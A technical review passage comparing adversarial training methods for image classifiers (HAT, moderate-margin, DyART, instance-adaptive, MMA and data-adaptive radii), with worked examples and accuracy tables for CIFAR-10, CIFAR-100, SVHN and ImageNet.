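The loss on the attacked frog is 0.31 with the boundary at 9, 0.018 at 12 and 0.000006 at 20. Any boundary beyond 8 gives the attacked frog the right label, but as the boundary moves out, the frog's loss keeps falling and only the attacked deer's loss rises. The two losses balance halfway between 8 and 32, so the boundary ends up at 20, two and a half times the radius from the frog.

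We now add a helper image labeled "deer" at 16, twice as far along the line as the attacked frog. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(b−16)), which grows as the boundary moves out. If this loss has a weight of 0.5, the total loss is lowest with the boundary at 12.4. The table shows how each boundary classifies two unseen images, an unaltered deer at 15 and a frog at 5 that an attack moves to 13.

| Training | Boundary | Unaltered deer at 15 | Frog attacked from 5 to 13 |
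|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 | Right | Wrong |
| Adversarial | 20 | Wrong | Right |
| Adversarial with helper | 12.4 | Right | Wrong |

The helper example restores the correct classification of the deer but leaves the frog vulnerable to attack. Some of the extra margin was useful, which fits the good results that Hou and Liu sometimes got by training with a radius larger than the test radius.

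The "wrong" label pulls the boundary back without bringing it inside the radius, because the boundary stays between the training frog at 8 and the helper at 16. A helper weight of 0.1 would put the boundary at 13.2, and a weight of 10 would put it at 10.8. This can fail if the network's output changes gradually. At a quarter of the steepness used here, a weight of 10 would pull the boundary inside the radius.

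### How HAT works

HAT applies the same idea to every training image, along whichever direction the attack finds.

1. Train a standard network on the same data and freeze its weights.
2. For each training image x, run PGD against the robust network to find a change δ within the radius. A pixel value of 100 might become 108.
3. Double the change to form the helper, x + 2δ. The same pixel value becomes 116. At a radius of 8/255, a helper can therefore differ from the original by up to 16 grey levels per pixel value.
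4. Give the helper the label that the standard network assigns to x + δ.
5. Update the robust network on a weighted sum of three losses.

Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, write out the sum for each image. In the notation used here, it is

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)+\gamma\,L\big(f(x+2\delta),\tilde y\big)$$

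where p is the robust network's list of class probabilities and ỹ is the helper label. The first two terms are the TRADES loss, with β as the weight on disagreement. The third is the helper loss, with weight γ. In their public code, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, use β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, after 50 epochs of standard training for the labelling network.

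The standard network provides the labels because it is more accurate on clean images, so it should better predict which class lies in a given direction. Each update needs one extra pass through each network, which is little computation compared with a ten-step attack. Yang, Kong and Kim still consider the need for a pre-trained network a drawback.

### When the helper label is unreliable

The attack targets the robust network, but the helper's label comes from the standard network, which the change δ may not fool. The helper then gets the original label, "frog", which pushes the boundary out to twice the radius and adds to the excess margin that HAT is meant to correct.

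The standard network can also misclassify the altered image as an unrelated class. Suppose the attack moves the frog towards the deer, but the standard network classifies the result as a truck. The boundary still moves back towards the frog, but the robust network learns to classify a faintly deer-like image as a truck. This mistake should be more common with a hundred classes than with ten, because there are more possible wrong classes.

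The radius also affects whether the helper's label is correct, because the helper is always twice as far from the original as the adversarial example. At a training radius of 12/255, the helper can differ from the original by 24 grey levels, which is sometimes enough for people to see another class. The label is then correct if the standard network predicts the class that people see, but the method does not ensure this.

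Anyone using HAT can check the helper labels on a few thousand training images. The share of images whose helper label matches the original label shows how often the helper example widens the margin instead of reducing it. Among the remaining images, the share whose helper label differs from the robust network's second choice suggests how often the helper label is an unrelated class. Both shares will change during training, so measuring them once at the start is not enough.

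### Results for HAT

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's repository lists a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data at 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% robust accuracy at 8/255, and at 79.30% and 33.47% at 12/255. A larger network improves both accuracies. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a WideResNet-34-10 trained with HAT at 86.12% clean accuracy and 51.75% under AutoAttack.

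The ResNet-18 lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy as the radius grew from 8/255 to 12/255, or 1.4 points per grey level. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, trained without helpers, lost 1.1 points per grey level between 4/255 and 8/255. The training recipes and radius intervals differ, but HAT does not appear to stop clean accuracy from falling as the radius grows.

The repository lists no PGD or TRADES networks beside these, so judging the helper examples requires comparisons by other researchers. Liang and colleagues trained networks with each method below, including their own, moderate-margin training. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a similar network for the house numbers of SVHN, and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. Accuracies are in %.

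| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.50 | 47.67 | 92.47 | 50.12 |
| TRADES | 81.57 | 48.33 | 91.25 | 53.44 |
| HAT | 85.95 | 47.28 | 92.88 | 51.06 |
| Moderate-margin | 85.32 | 48.49 | 93.45 | 52.13 |

On CIFAR-10, HAT had 4.4 points higher clean accuracy than TRADES and 1.1 points lower robust accuracy. Different penalty weights may explain part of these differences. Liang and colleagues used a weight of 6 for TRADES and the original settings for HAT, which set the weight to 2.5 in the repository. Lowering the weight in TRADES also raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, even without helper examples.

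Their HAT network also differs from the repository's by 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points of robust accuracy, although both are ResNet-18s trained for the same radius. These differences are as large as many of the gains reported in papers on this subject, so only networks trained within the same study can be compared fairly.

Yang, Kong and Kim's test is stronger because they repeated each run with three random seeds. They used a WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 for SVHN, and tested the networks with AutoAttack.

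| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.02 | 53.98 | 62.20 | 28.66 | 92.75 | 47.66 |
| TRADES | 85.86 | 54.31 | 62.23 | 29.07 | 91.62 | 51.06 |
| HAT | 86.98 | 54.63 | 60.42 | 29.42 | 91.72 | 51.67 |

On CIFAR-10, HAT beat TRADES by 1.1 points in clean accuracy and 0.3 points in robust accuracy. The standard errors of these differences are about 0.13 and 0.11 points, so both gains are probably real. Lowering the penalty weight alone should not have raised both accuracies. HAT matched PGD training in clean accuracy and beat it by 0.65 points in robust accuracy.

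On CIFAR-100, HAT lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points relative to either method, many times the standard error. The cause could be unreliable helper labels, since the standard network assigns them from a hundred classes, or a badly chosen helper weight. On SVHN, the clean accuracies of HAT and TRADES were too close to distinguish.

*HALO* (2025), which proposes a robust way to detect inputs unlike the training data, describes HAT as achieving a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than TRADES, at similar robust accuracy. This description fits the CIFAR-10 result but not the CIFAR-100 result.

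HAT still improves clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the training set includes extra images. Yang, Kong and Kim compared it with an earlier TRADES recipe that used the same extra images. With 500,000 additional photographs, HAT raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 87.67% to 88.98% and a WideResNet-28-10's from 90.47% to 91.50%. With a million synthetic images, it raised the ResNet-18's from 83.46% to 86.09%. Robust accuracy also rose in all three cases, by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

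Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some classes falls. In Yang, Kong and Kim's CIFAR-10 comparison, accuracy on the least accurate class fell from 67.1% under TRADES to 65.4% under HAT, while overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, so the fall could be due to chance. But the standard deviation of accuracy across classes also grew, from 9.3 to 11.1 points.

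### The share of the clean cost that HAT recovers

Neither comparison includes a standard network, but the share of lost accuracy that HAT recovered can be estimated using Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18, which scored 95.09% on CIFAR-10. Against that baseline, Liang and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 13.5 points with TRADES, of which HAT recovered 4.4, or about a third. With PGD training, it lost 11.6 points, of which HAT recovered 2.5, or about a fifth. Robust accuracy fell slightly in both cases.

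The nearest available baseline for Yang, Kong and Kim's larger network is Hou and Liu's WideResNet-28-10, which has a clean accuracy of 95.37%. Relative to that baseline, TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points and PGD training lowered it by 8.4 points. HAT recovered about an eighth of the drop from TRADES and none of the drop from PGD training.

Comparing HAT only with TRADES overstates its benefit. In both studies, TRADES had lower clean accuracy than PGD training on CIFAR-10, so part of HAT's gain over TRADES only makes up for that difference. A user who switches from PGD training to HAT on CIFAR-10 should expect between no gain and two or three points of clean accuracy.

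### Moderate-margin training

Liang and colleagues tried to limit excess margin without helper examples. They argued that a uniform radius is too large for images near the boundary, because the attack pushes them in among images of another class.

The method first estimates each training image's margin in a network trained at 8/255, using DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and takes the shortest step across it. Images that this network misclassifies get no perturbation. Of those it classifies correctly, the 40% nearest the boundary get a radius of 5/255, the next 30% get 10/255 and the furthest 30% get 15/255. To save time, the experiments used the network's largest output score, or logit, instead of the margin to sort images. The method also penalises differences between the outputs of the network being trained and those of a teacher network trained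 at 6/255.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 83.50% under PGD training to 85.32%, and robust accuracy from 47.67% to 48.49%. HAT's clean accuracy was 0.6 points higher than that of moderate-margin training, but its robust accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

These gains don't show that smaller margins helped. Liang and colleagues estimated the margins of 10,000 training images and found that their own method left many fewer images with small margins than PGD training did, and more with large ones. Their method also had higher clean accuracy than PGD training. TRADES had the largest margins of all but the lowest clean accuracy of the three, so clean accuracy evidently doesn't depend on margin size alone. However, these were overall margins, and the margins along fixed attack directions might rank the methods differently.

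Changing the radius for images near the boundary had little effect on clean accuracy, which was 85.15% with 3/255, 85.32% with 5/255 and 84.77% with 7/255. If excess margin around these images were a major cause of the loss in clean accuracy, the smallest radius should have helped more.

Putting more images in the small-radius group raised clean accuracy from 85.32% to 87.71% but lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.58% to 52.13%, which is the usual trade-off between the two. Students of teachers with higher clean accuracy also had higher clean accuracy, so some of the gain may come from the teacher instead of from better-placed margins.

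### Helper examples inside the radius

*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) also uses the term "helper", but for almost the opposite kind of example. As PGD perturbs an image, the method saves the first version that the network misclassifies. This version lies just across the boundary and within the radius, and it keeps its true label. Training on it pushes the boundary away from the original image, whereas training on a HAT helper pulls the boundary closer.

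They added these boundary examples to methods that prevent robust overfitting, a decline in robust accuracy when adversarial training goes on too long. One method perturbs the network's weights during training, and another keeps predictions close to a running average of earlier ones. The table shows the effect of adding boundary examples to both methods combined, for a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255. Accuracies (%) are averages of five runs, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

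| Dataset | Clean, without | Clean, with | Robust, without | Robust, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 83.71 | 50.67 | 50.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.60 | 62.50 | 27.08 | 26.57 |
| SVHN | 91.53 | 92.43 | 51.57 | 51.27 |

The 5.9-point gain on CIFAR-100, the dataset where HAT lowered clean accuracy, is larger than any of HAT's gains over TRADES. Robust accuracy fell by at most half a point on all three datasets. Hameed and Buesser picked the best epoch of each run on the test set, which probably makes all the figures slightly too high but should not favour one method much.

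Training on milder attacks can therefore raise clean accuracy without a label that pulls the boundary back. Adding clean images also raised clean accuracy, but it lowered robust accuracy. The boundary examples may substitute for clean images while being hard enough to preserve robustness. Excess margin is not needed to explain the gain, so higher clean accuracy after adding another kind of training example is weak evidence that excess margin was the problem.

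### Margins that shrink during training

Excess margin suggests a boundary that moves away from every image and sometimes goes too far. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, found that it also moves towards many images that need more protection. They defined the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which the image's margin R changes during training:

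$$s(x,t)=\frac{d}{dt}R(x,t)$$

A positive speed means the margin is growing. Xu and colleagues derived a formula for the speed from the gradients at the nearest boundary point, so they could calculate it for one training step without measuring every margin twice.

The experiment used two partly trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. One, from standard training, had 85% clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. The other, from adversarial training, had 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under PGD. Each network received one adversarial training step at radius 8/255 on a batch of images, and the decision boundary's speed was calculated for each image the network classified correctly. Among those with a margin below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step trained on these same images.

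Later steps may restore a margin that one step reduced, so a single step does not show where the boundary ends up. The result also concerns the margin to the nearest point on the boundary, not the margin along a fixed attack direction. But it shows that adversarial training does not enlarge every margin. A network may have too much margin around some images and too little around others, so shrinking every margin would further reduce margins that are already too small.

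Xu and colleagues' own method, DyART, trains on the margins directly. It adds to the ordinary clean loss a cost that depends on each correctly classified image's margin:

$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R<r_0\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In DyART, the constant α controls how strongly training favours the smallest margins. On CIFAR-10 the threshold r₀ was 16/255, so increasing a margin beyond that did not lower the loss. Finding the exact margin is slow, so DyART uses a lower bound that is quicker to compute.

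These are the accuracies (%) with AutoAttack at 8/255, using a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Tiny-ImageNet clean | Tiny-ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.65 | 53.20 | 48.09 | 16.46 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 54.28 | 46.68 | 16.76 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 54.69 | 49.71 | 18.02 |

On CIFAR-10, DyART had more clean accuracy than TRADES but no more than PGD training, like HAT in Yang, Kong and Kim's comparison. On Tiny-ImageNet, its clean and robust accuracy were both 1.6 points higher than with PGD training. This is the best evidence here that controlling margins can help when there are many classes. However, DyART both protects the smallest margins and stops rewarding the largest ones, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

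At a test radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, TRADES scored 21.59% and DyART 20.79%. Margin that is excessive for attacks of 8/255 is still useful against larger ones, so whether to remove it depends on the largest attack the network has to withstand.

Adding data made a bigger difference than either way of handling margins. RobustBench lists a DyART network of the same architecture, trained with ten million synthetic images, at 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was 8.1 points lower without the synthetic images.

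### Whether hard images are learned too well

Many methods give extra weight to hard images, which an attack can still push across the boundary after adversarial training. This weighting is based on the assumption that the network has not learned to resist changes to these images well enough. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that the network has learned to resist such changes too well, and that the boundary is too close to these images.

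They measured how much an attack changes a ResNet-18's logits on CIFAR-10. In a standard network tested with random changes of up to 8/255, the logits changed more for images the network got wrong than for those it got right. After PGD training, the attack instead changed the logits less for the images it succeeded on than for those it failed on.

They concluded that training had taught the network to treat the perturbations on hard images as noise. The network then ignores information that could help to place the boundary correctly. Their method, RPAT, makes the network's internal representation h change steadily between the clean image x and the attacked image x′:

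$$\|h(x+a(x'-x))-h(x)\| = a\,\|h(x')-h(x)\| \quad\text{for } 0\le a\le 1$$

For example, halfway to the attacked image, the representation should have changed half as much as it does at the attacked image. Wang and Liu report that this improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Their measurements have a simpler explanation. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 point in the logits for a blurry frog and by 8 points for a clear one. An attack that lowers the lead by 1.2 points makes the network misclassify the blurry frog, while one that lowers it by 4 leaves the clear frog correctly classified. The successful attack caused the smaller change because the blurry frog's lead was small to begin with, so we can infer little from this pattern about whether the network learned the blurry frog too well.

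Xu and colleagues also warn that an image with a large lead in the logits is not necessarily far from the decision boundary in input space. Wang and Liu's results are therefore good evidence that failed images start close to being misclassified, but weaker evidence of over-learning. The results are compatible with excess margin on other images, since the images that an attack still defeats are those with too little margin.

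### Cause or correlate

Excess margin plausibly causes some of the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but this has not been established. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli observed larger margins along attack directions together with lower clean accuracy. That is a correlation, and adversarial training also changes many other things in the network, including which features it uses. A network that drops weak features would also tend to have a larger margin in the directions where those features used to change its answer, so the extra margin could be a result of losing those features.

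HAT provides more than correlational evidence because it changes the decision boundary, and it improves both clean and robust accuracy over TRADES on CIFAR-10, which supports the excess-margin explanation. But the helper labels also pass on what the standard network has learned about directions between classes, much as the teacher does in moderate-margin training. Either this information or the change in margin could raise clean accuracy. The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 further limits how widely the explanation can apply.

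Four comparisons at a single radius would help to separate the explanations:

1. **Set the helper weight to zero and keep β at 2.5.** This is TRADES with the same penalty weight as HAT, so any remaining difference comes from the helpers.
2. **Put the standard network's knowledge in without the helpers.** Train the robust network to match the standard network's outputs on clean images only. If this gives the same gain, the position of the boundary beyond the radius probably matters little.
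3. **Measure the margins along the same directions before and after adding helpers.** If clean accuracy rises and these margins don't shrink, excess margin is not the explanation.
4. **Vary the distance of the helper.** Try x + 1.5δ and x + 3δ as well as x + 2δ. If excess margin is the cause, nearer helpers should recover more clean accuracy, at least until they begin to reduce robust accuracy.

Each comparison should plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy for several values of β, because a reader can't tell from a single pair of numbers whether a method is better or just trades one accuracy for the other. Yang, Kong and Kim plotted these curves for HAT, TRADES and their own method, which uses no helpers and penalizes easily attacked images more heavily. Their method was better at every setting they tried. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it reached 87.65% clean accuracy and 55.15%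 accuracy under AutoAttack, which are 0.7 and 0.5 points higher than HAT. So even where HAT works, the same gain is possible without training on examples beyond the radius.

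## Giving each image or each threat its own radius

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same radius for every training image, although some images lie much closer to another class than others do. A radius of 8/255 may be too large for a blurry picture of a bird that a small change turns into a deer, and needlessly small for a sharp photograph of a ship. Moderate-margin training sorts images into groups with different radii. Other methods adjust each image's radius separately during training.

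*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) illustrates the problem with a CIFAR-10 image of a bird. The ball of radius 8/255 around it contains images that look like deer. The ideal radius for each image would be the largest that includes no images of another class. Nobody knows that distance in advance, so Balaji and colleagues estimate it from whether attacks on the current network succeed.

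### Instance-adaptive training

The method stores one radius per training image and updates it once per epoch.

1. For the first five or ten epochs, train every image at 8/255. A new network guesses almost at random, so nearly every attack would succeed and the radii would shrink too fast.
2. After that, attack each image with PGD at its stored radius plus a step γ. If the network still gives the right label, this larger radius becomes the candidate.
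3. If that attack succeeds, attack again at the stored radius. If the network withstands this, the stored radius is the candidate.
4. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is the stored radius minus γ.
5. Move the stored radius a fraction β of the way to the candidate:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}} + \beta\,\varepsilon_{\text{candidate}}$$

6. Train on the image after an attack within the new radius. If the network misclassifies the image even without an attack, train on the unaltered image.

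On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9 grey levels and β is 0.1, so in each epoch a radius rises by 0.19 grey levels, stays the same or falls by 0.19. One image's radius might develop like this after the warm-up:

| Epoch | Old radius | Attack at old radius + 1.9 | Attack at old radius | Candidate | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | Fails | Not needed | 9.90 | 8.19 |
| 2 | 8.19 | Succeeds | Fails | 8.19 | 8.19 |
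| 3 | 8.19 | Succeeds | Succeeds | 6.29 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 8.00 | Succeeds | Succeeds | 6.10 | 7.81 |

If every later attack succeeded, this radius would take about 41 more epochs to reach zero. Most radii don't shrink like that. The average settled at around 11 grey levels, so the method raises radii more than it lowers them.

The table compares the method with training at a fixed 8/255. Robust accuracy (%) is for PGD with 1,000 steps at 8/255.

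| Dataset | Network | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83.20 | 87.26 | 42.36 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85 | 91.34 | 44.84 | 46.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 55.11 | 63.90 | 19.91 | 17.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58 | 68.80 | 25.49 | 24.36 |

Balaji and colleagues elsewhere give the larger CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy as 90.67%, so its gain is either 4.5 or 3.8 points. The adaptive radii recovered between 37% and 52% of the clean accuracy that adversarial training lost relative to the group's own standard networks.

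A smaller fixed radius would also raise clean accuracy, but it would lose more robust accuracy than an adaptive radius does. When Hou and Liu lowered the radius of their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 8/255 to 4/255, it gained 4.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 6.5 points under PGD at 8/255. The adaptive ResNet-18 gained 4.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.2 under the same attack. Balaji and colleagues trained networks at each fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and their adaptive networks lay above the resulting curve of clean against robust accuracy.

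The larger CIFAR-10 network's gain in robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. Under attacks computed on a separately trained copy, its accuracy was 62.77% when it was trained with a fixed radius and 58.20% when it was trained with adaptive radii.

### Max-margin training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use each image's own margin, written d(x), as its training radius. The objective is

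$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max}-d(x)\big) + \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} L(\theta,x,y)$$

The first sum favors larger margins up to a limit d_max, and the second covers misclassified images, which the method trains on unaltered. To find d(x), the method runs PGD at the length it stored for that image in the previous epoch, say eight grey levels. If the network misclassifies the attacked image, the method searches along the attack's direction between zero and eight for the point where the answer changes, perhaps at 5.3. If the network is still right, the method searches beyond eight. It then trains on the image at that boundary point, with a third of the total weight on clean images.

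Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point increases the margin. Training at a fixed radius does not guarantee this for hard images. If the boundary is three grey levels from an image and the training radius is eight, a training step can lower the loss at eight while leaving the boundary in place or even moving it closer. This may explain why Xu and colleagues found that a single training step moved the boundary closer to more than a quarter of the vulnerable images.

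On CIFAR-10, with accuracies in % and PGD attacks that include some transferred from other networks, the results were:

| Training | Clean | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| Fixed radius 16/255 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| MMA, limit 12/255 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| MMA, limit 20/255 | 86.56 | 46.89 | 16.55 |
| MMA, limit 32/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 |

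With a limit of 20/255, MMA beat training with a fixed radius of 8/255 on all three measures. Its clean accuracy was also less sensitive to the setting. Raising MMA's limit from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, while doubling the fixed radius lowered it by 16.3.

Stronger attacks undermine these results. *Robust Alignment* lists an MMA network with 85.50% clean accuracy but only 37.20% accuracy under AutoAttack. It also lists a fixed-radius network with averaged weights, which scored 83.50% clean and 49.89% under AutoAttack. Both networks are PreActResNet-18s, a variant of the ResNet-18. The figures come from different studies, but a gap of almost 13 points is too large for differences in the training recipe alone to explain. MMA therefore appears to gain its clean accuracy by giving up a good deal of robustness.

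In *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Liang (2020) give every image a tiny radius and increase it by a fixed step each epoch until an attack crosses the decision boundary. The radius then shrinks back to the distance at which the crossing occurred. Ideally, growth stops when the balls around images of two classes meet. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes of points, this method put the boundary close to midway between the classes, whereas TRADES and training with a fixed radius both put it far from most points of one class.

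### Data-adaptive training

In the previous methods, the robust network itself determines how large its attacks should be. *One Size Does NOT Fit All* (Yang and Xu, 2022) instead uses a second classifier, which takes the robust network's internal features as input but is trained only on clean images. Yang and Xu argued that this classifier better shows where the natural boundary between two classes lies.

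For each attacked image x′, let s be the second classifier's highest class probability minus its probability for the true class. The radius for the next epoch is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\min\Big(\varepsilon_{\max},\;\frac{\rho}{s}\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}}\Big)$$

where ρ is the permitted overshoot. Suppose ρ is 0.05 and a frog has a radius of eight grey levels. After the attack, the second classifier gives "deer" 45% and "frog" 35%, so s is 0.10 and the radius halves to four. If the next attack produces 40% and 36%, s is 0.04 and the radius rises to five. Once "frog" has the highest probability again, s is zero and the radius returns to its maximum. A radius can therefore change by several grey levels in one epoch, compared with 0.19 in instance-adaptive training. Yang and Xu start with ρ at 0.05 and raise it to 0.2 and then 0.3 late in training, so that later attacks can go further.

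With a fixed radius, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 84.66% on clean images and 43.66% under AutoAttack. Data-adaptive radii raised these scores to 88.31% and 44.32%. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 92.74% to 93.82% and robust accuracy from 51.09% to 52.33%. Adding the method to TRADES on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points and robust accuracy by 0.6. These results are better than MMA's because they hold up under AutoAttack. But a simpler method that stops the attack early reached 88.26% and 43.28% in the same comparison, so most of the clean gain doesn't require a radius for each image.

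The maximum radius also matters. In the main experiments it was about 8/255, so Yang and Xu could only shrink radii. When they raised the maximum by a quarter, allowing larger attacks on easy images, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.89% to 51.72%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.31% to 86.93%.

### Images near the boundary in recent work

Researchers still disagree about whether images close to the decision boundary should get extra weight or weaker attacks. *Robust Alignment* tests this on images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack of radius 0.8/255. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was almost the same whether training used a radius of zero, 0.8/255 or the full 8/255 for these images, and the 0.8/255 attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images sharply reduced robustness.

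The full method trains boundary images at 0.8/255 and also penalizes differences between the model's predictions for blends of two attacked copies of an image and its blended predictions for the clean copies. Averaged over three runs, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.56% to 58.53% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.02% to 25.65%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

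Much of this improvement may come from the penalty. An earlier method with a similar penalty but a single radius scored 83.42% and 47.72% on CIFAR-10, too close to the new method's scores to tell the two apart with three runs. In an ablation in the same work, however, the penalty and the varying radii each contributed some of the gain.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the radius more clearly in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks and divided each batch of 128 images into 32 groups by the network's confidence in the true class. Lowering the radius from 8/255 to 4/255 for only the four images with the lowest confidence in each batch raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points. Raising it to 12/255 for low-confidence images could make robustness to multi-step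 attacks collapse.

Zhao and colleagues' method ranks the images in each batch by confidence. With the default settings, about eight of the least confident images get a radius of 4/255, about eight of the most confident get 12/255, and the rest stay near 8/255. Removing this allocation from the full method lowered clean accuracy from 82.67% to 81.70%. It also lowered accuracy under C&W, an attack on the gap between the network's output scores, from 49.86% to 49.58%. They report 59.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, almost four points above the method they built on, but the gap nearly disappears under AutoAttack, where the two methods scored 48.08% and 48.06%.

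Changing the radius for every image at once does not bring the same benefit. Wang and Liu tested ReBAT, an existing training method, and raised the radius to 10/255 after the first learning-rate cut. Clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

### Whether hard images lose their protection

An image that trains at 3/255 may be easy to attack at 8/255, so clean accuracy could rise at the expense of exactly the images that most need protection. The ImageNet results of Balaji and colleagues show how large the loss can be. These are accuracies (%) for a ResNet-50 under attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class, which are easier to withstand than attacks free to aim for any class:

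| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 16/255 | 50.99 | 50.89 | 49.11 | 44.71 | 35.82 |
| Instance-adaptive | 62.71 | 61.52 | 54.63 | 39.90 | 22.72 |

The adaptive network gained 11.7 points of accuracy on clean images and lost 13.1 points against attacks at the full radius. It was more accurate against attacks up to 8/255 but less accurate from 12/255. A smaller fixed radius might have produced much the same pattern, but the ImageNet comparison doesn't include one.

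The CIFAR-10 losses are smaller, but they are averages over all test images. If a tenth of the images accounted for an entire 1.2-point drop, robust accuracy on that tenth would fall by 12 points. The fall could be even larger if bigger radii improved robust accuracy on easy images, because those gains would offset it in the average. An attacker who can choose which image to alter would choose one of the weakened images.

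However, a fixed radius may give these images little protection anyway. Ding and colleagues measured the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training at a fixed L2 radius of 2.5, 37.8% of them had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. That radius is five times the usual one, and the count includes images that the network misclassifies without any attack, which have a margin of zero. Even so, many images had gained almost nothing from a large training radius. The boundary-image experiment in *Robust Alignment* also suggests this, since weakening the attacks on the most fragile images left overall robustness unchanged.

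Neither result resolves the question for images with intermediate margins. An image with a margin of six grey levels can still be defended, and cutting its training radius from eight to five could make it vulnerable. A direct test would group the test images by their margin in a separate reference network, then compare the robust accuracy of the adaptive and fixed-radius networks at the full radius within each group. The objection fails if the adaptive network is no worse on the hardest groups.

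Some of the lost robustness may not matter, because the usual definition of robust accuracy counts a prediction as wrong even when the attack has visibly changed the image's class and the network has changed its prediction to match. Balaji and colleagues show several images with small radii that look ambiguous and seem to change class under larger attacks. But their rule shrinks the radius whenever an attack succeeds, whether the image is ambiguous or the network is weak. Asking people to label attacked versions of the images with the smallest radii would separate the two cases.

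### One network for many radii

The threat can vary as well as the image. Instead of training a separate network for each expected attack, Hou and Liu train one threat-conditional network that takes ε as a second input. A fixed formula first turns ε into a list of sines and cosines at randomly chosen frequencies, which makes it easier for the network to respond differently to nearby radii. A small additional network then converts this list into a scale Γ and a shift B for each channel, that is, each of the feature maps inside a layer:

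$$h_{\text{new}} = \big(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon)\big)\,h + B(\varepsilon)$$

A scale of −0.1 and a shift of 0.05 change a channel value of 2.0 to 1.85. All other weights are the same at every ε. For a ResNet-18, the conditioning increases the parameter count by 4.6% and adds almost no computation. The learned scales generally fall as ε rises, which Hou and Liu interpret as damping features that an attack could exploit.

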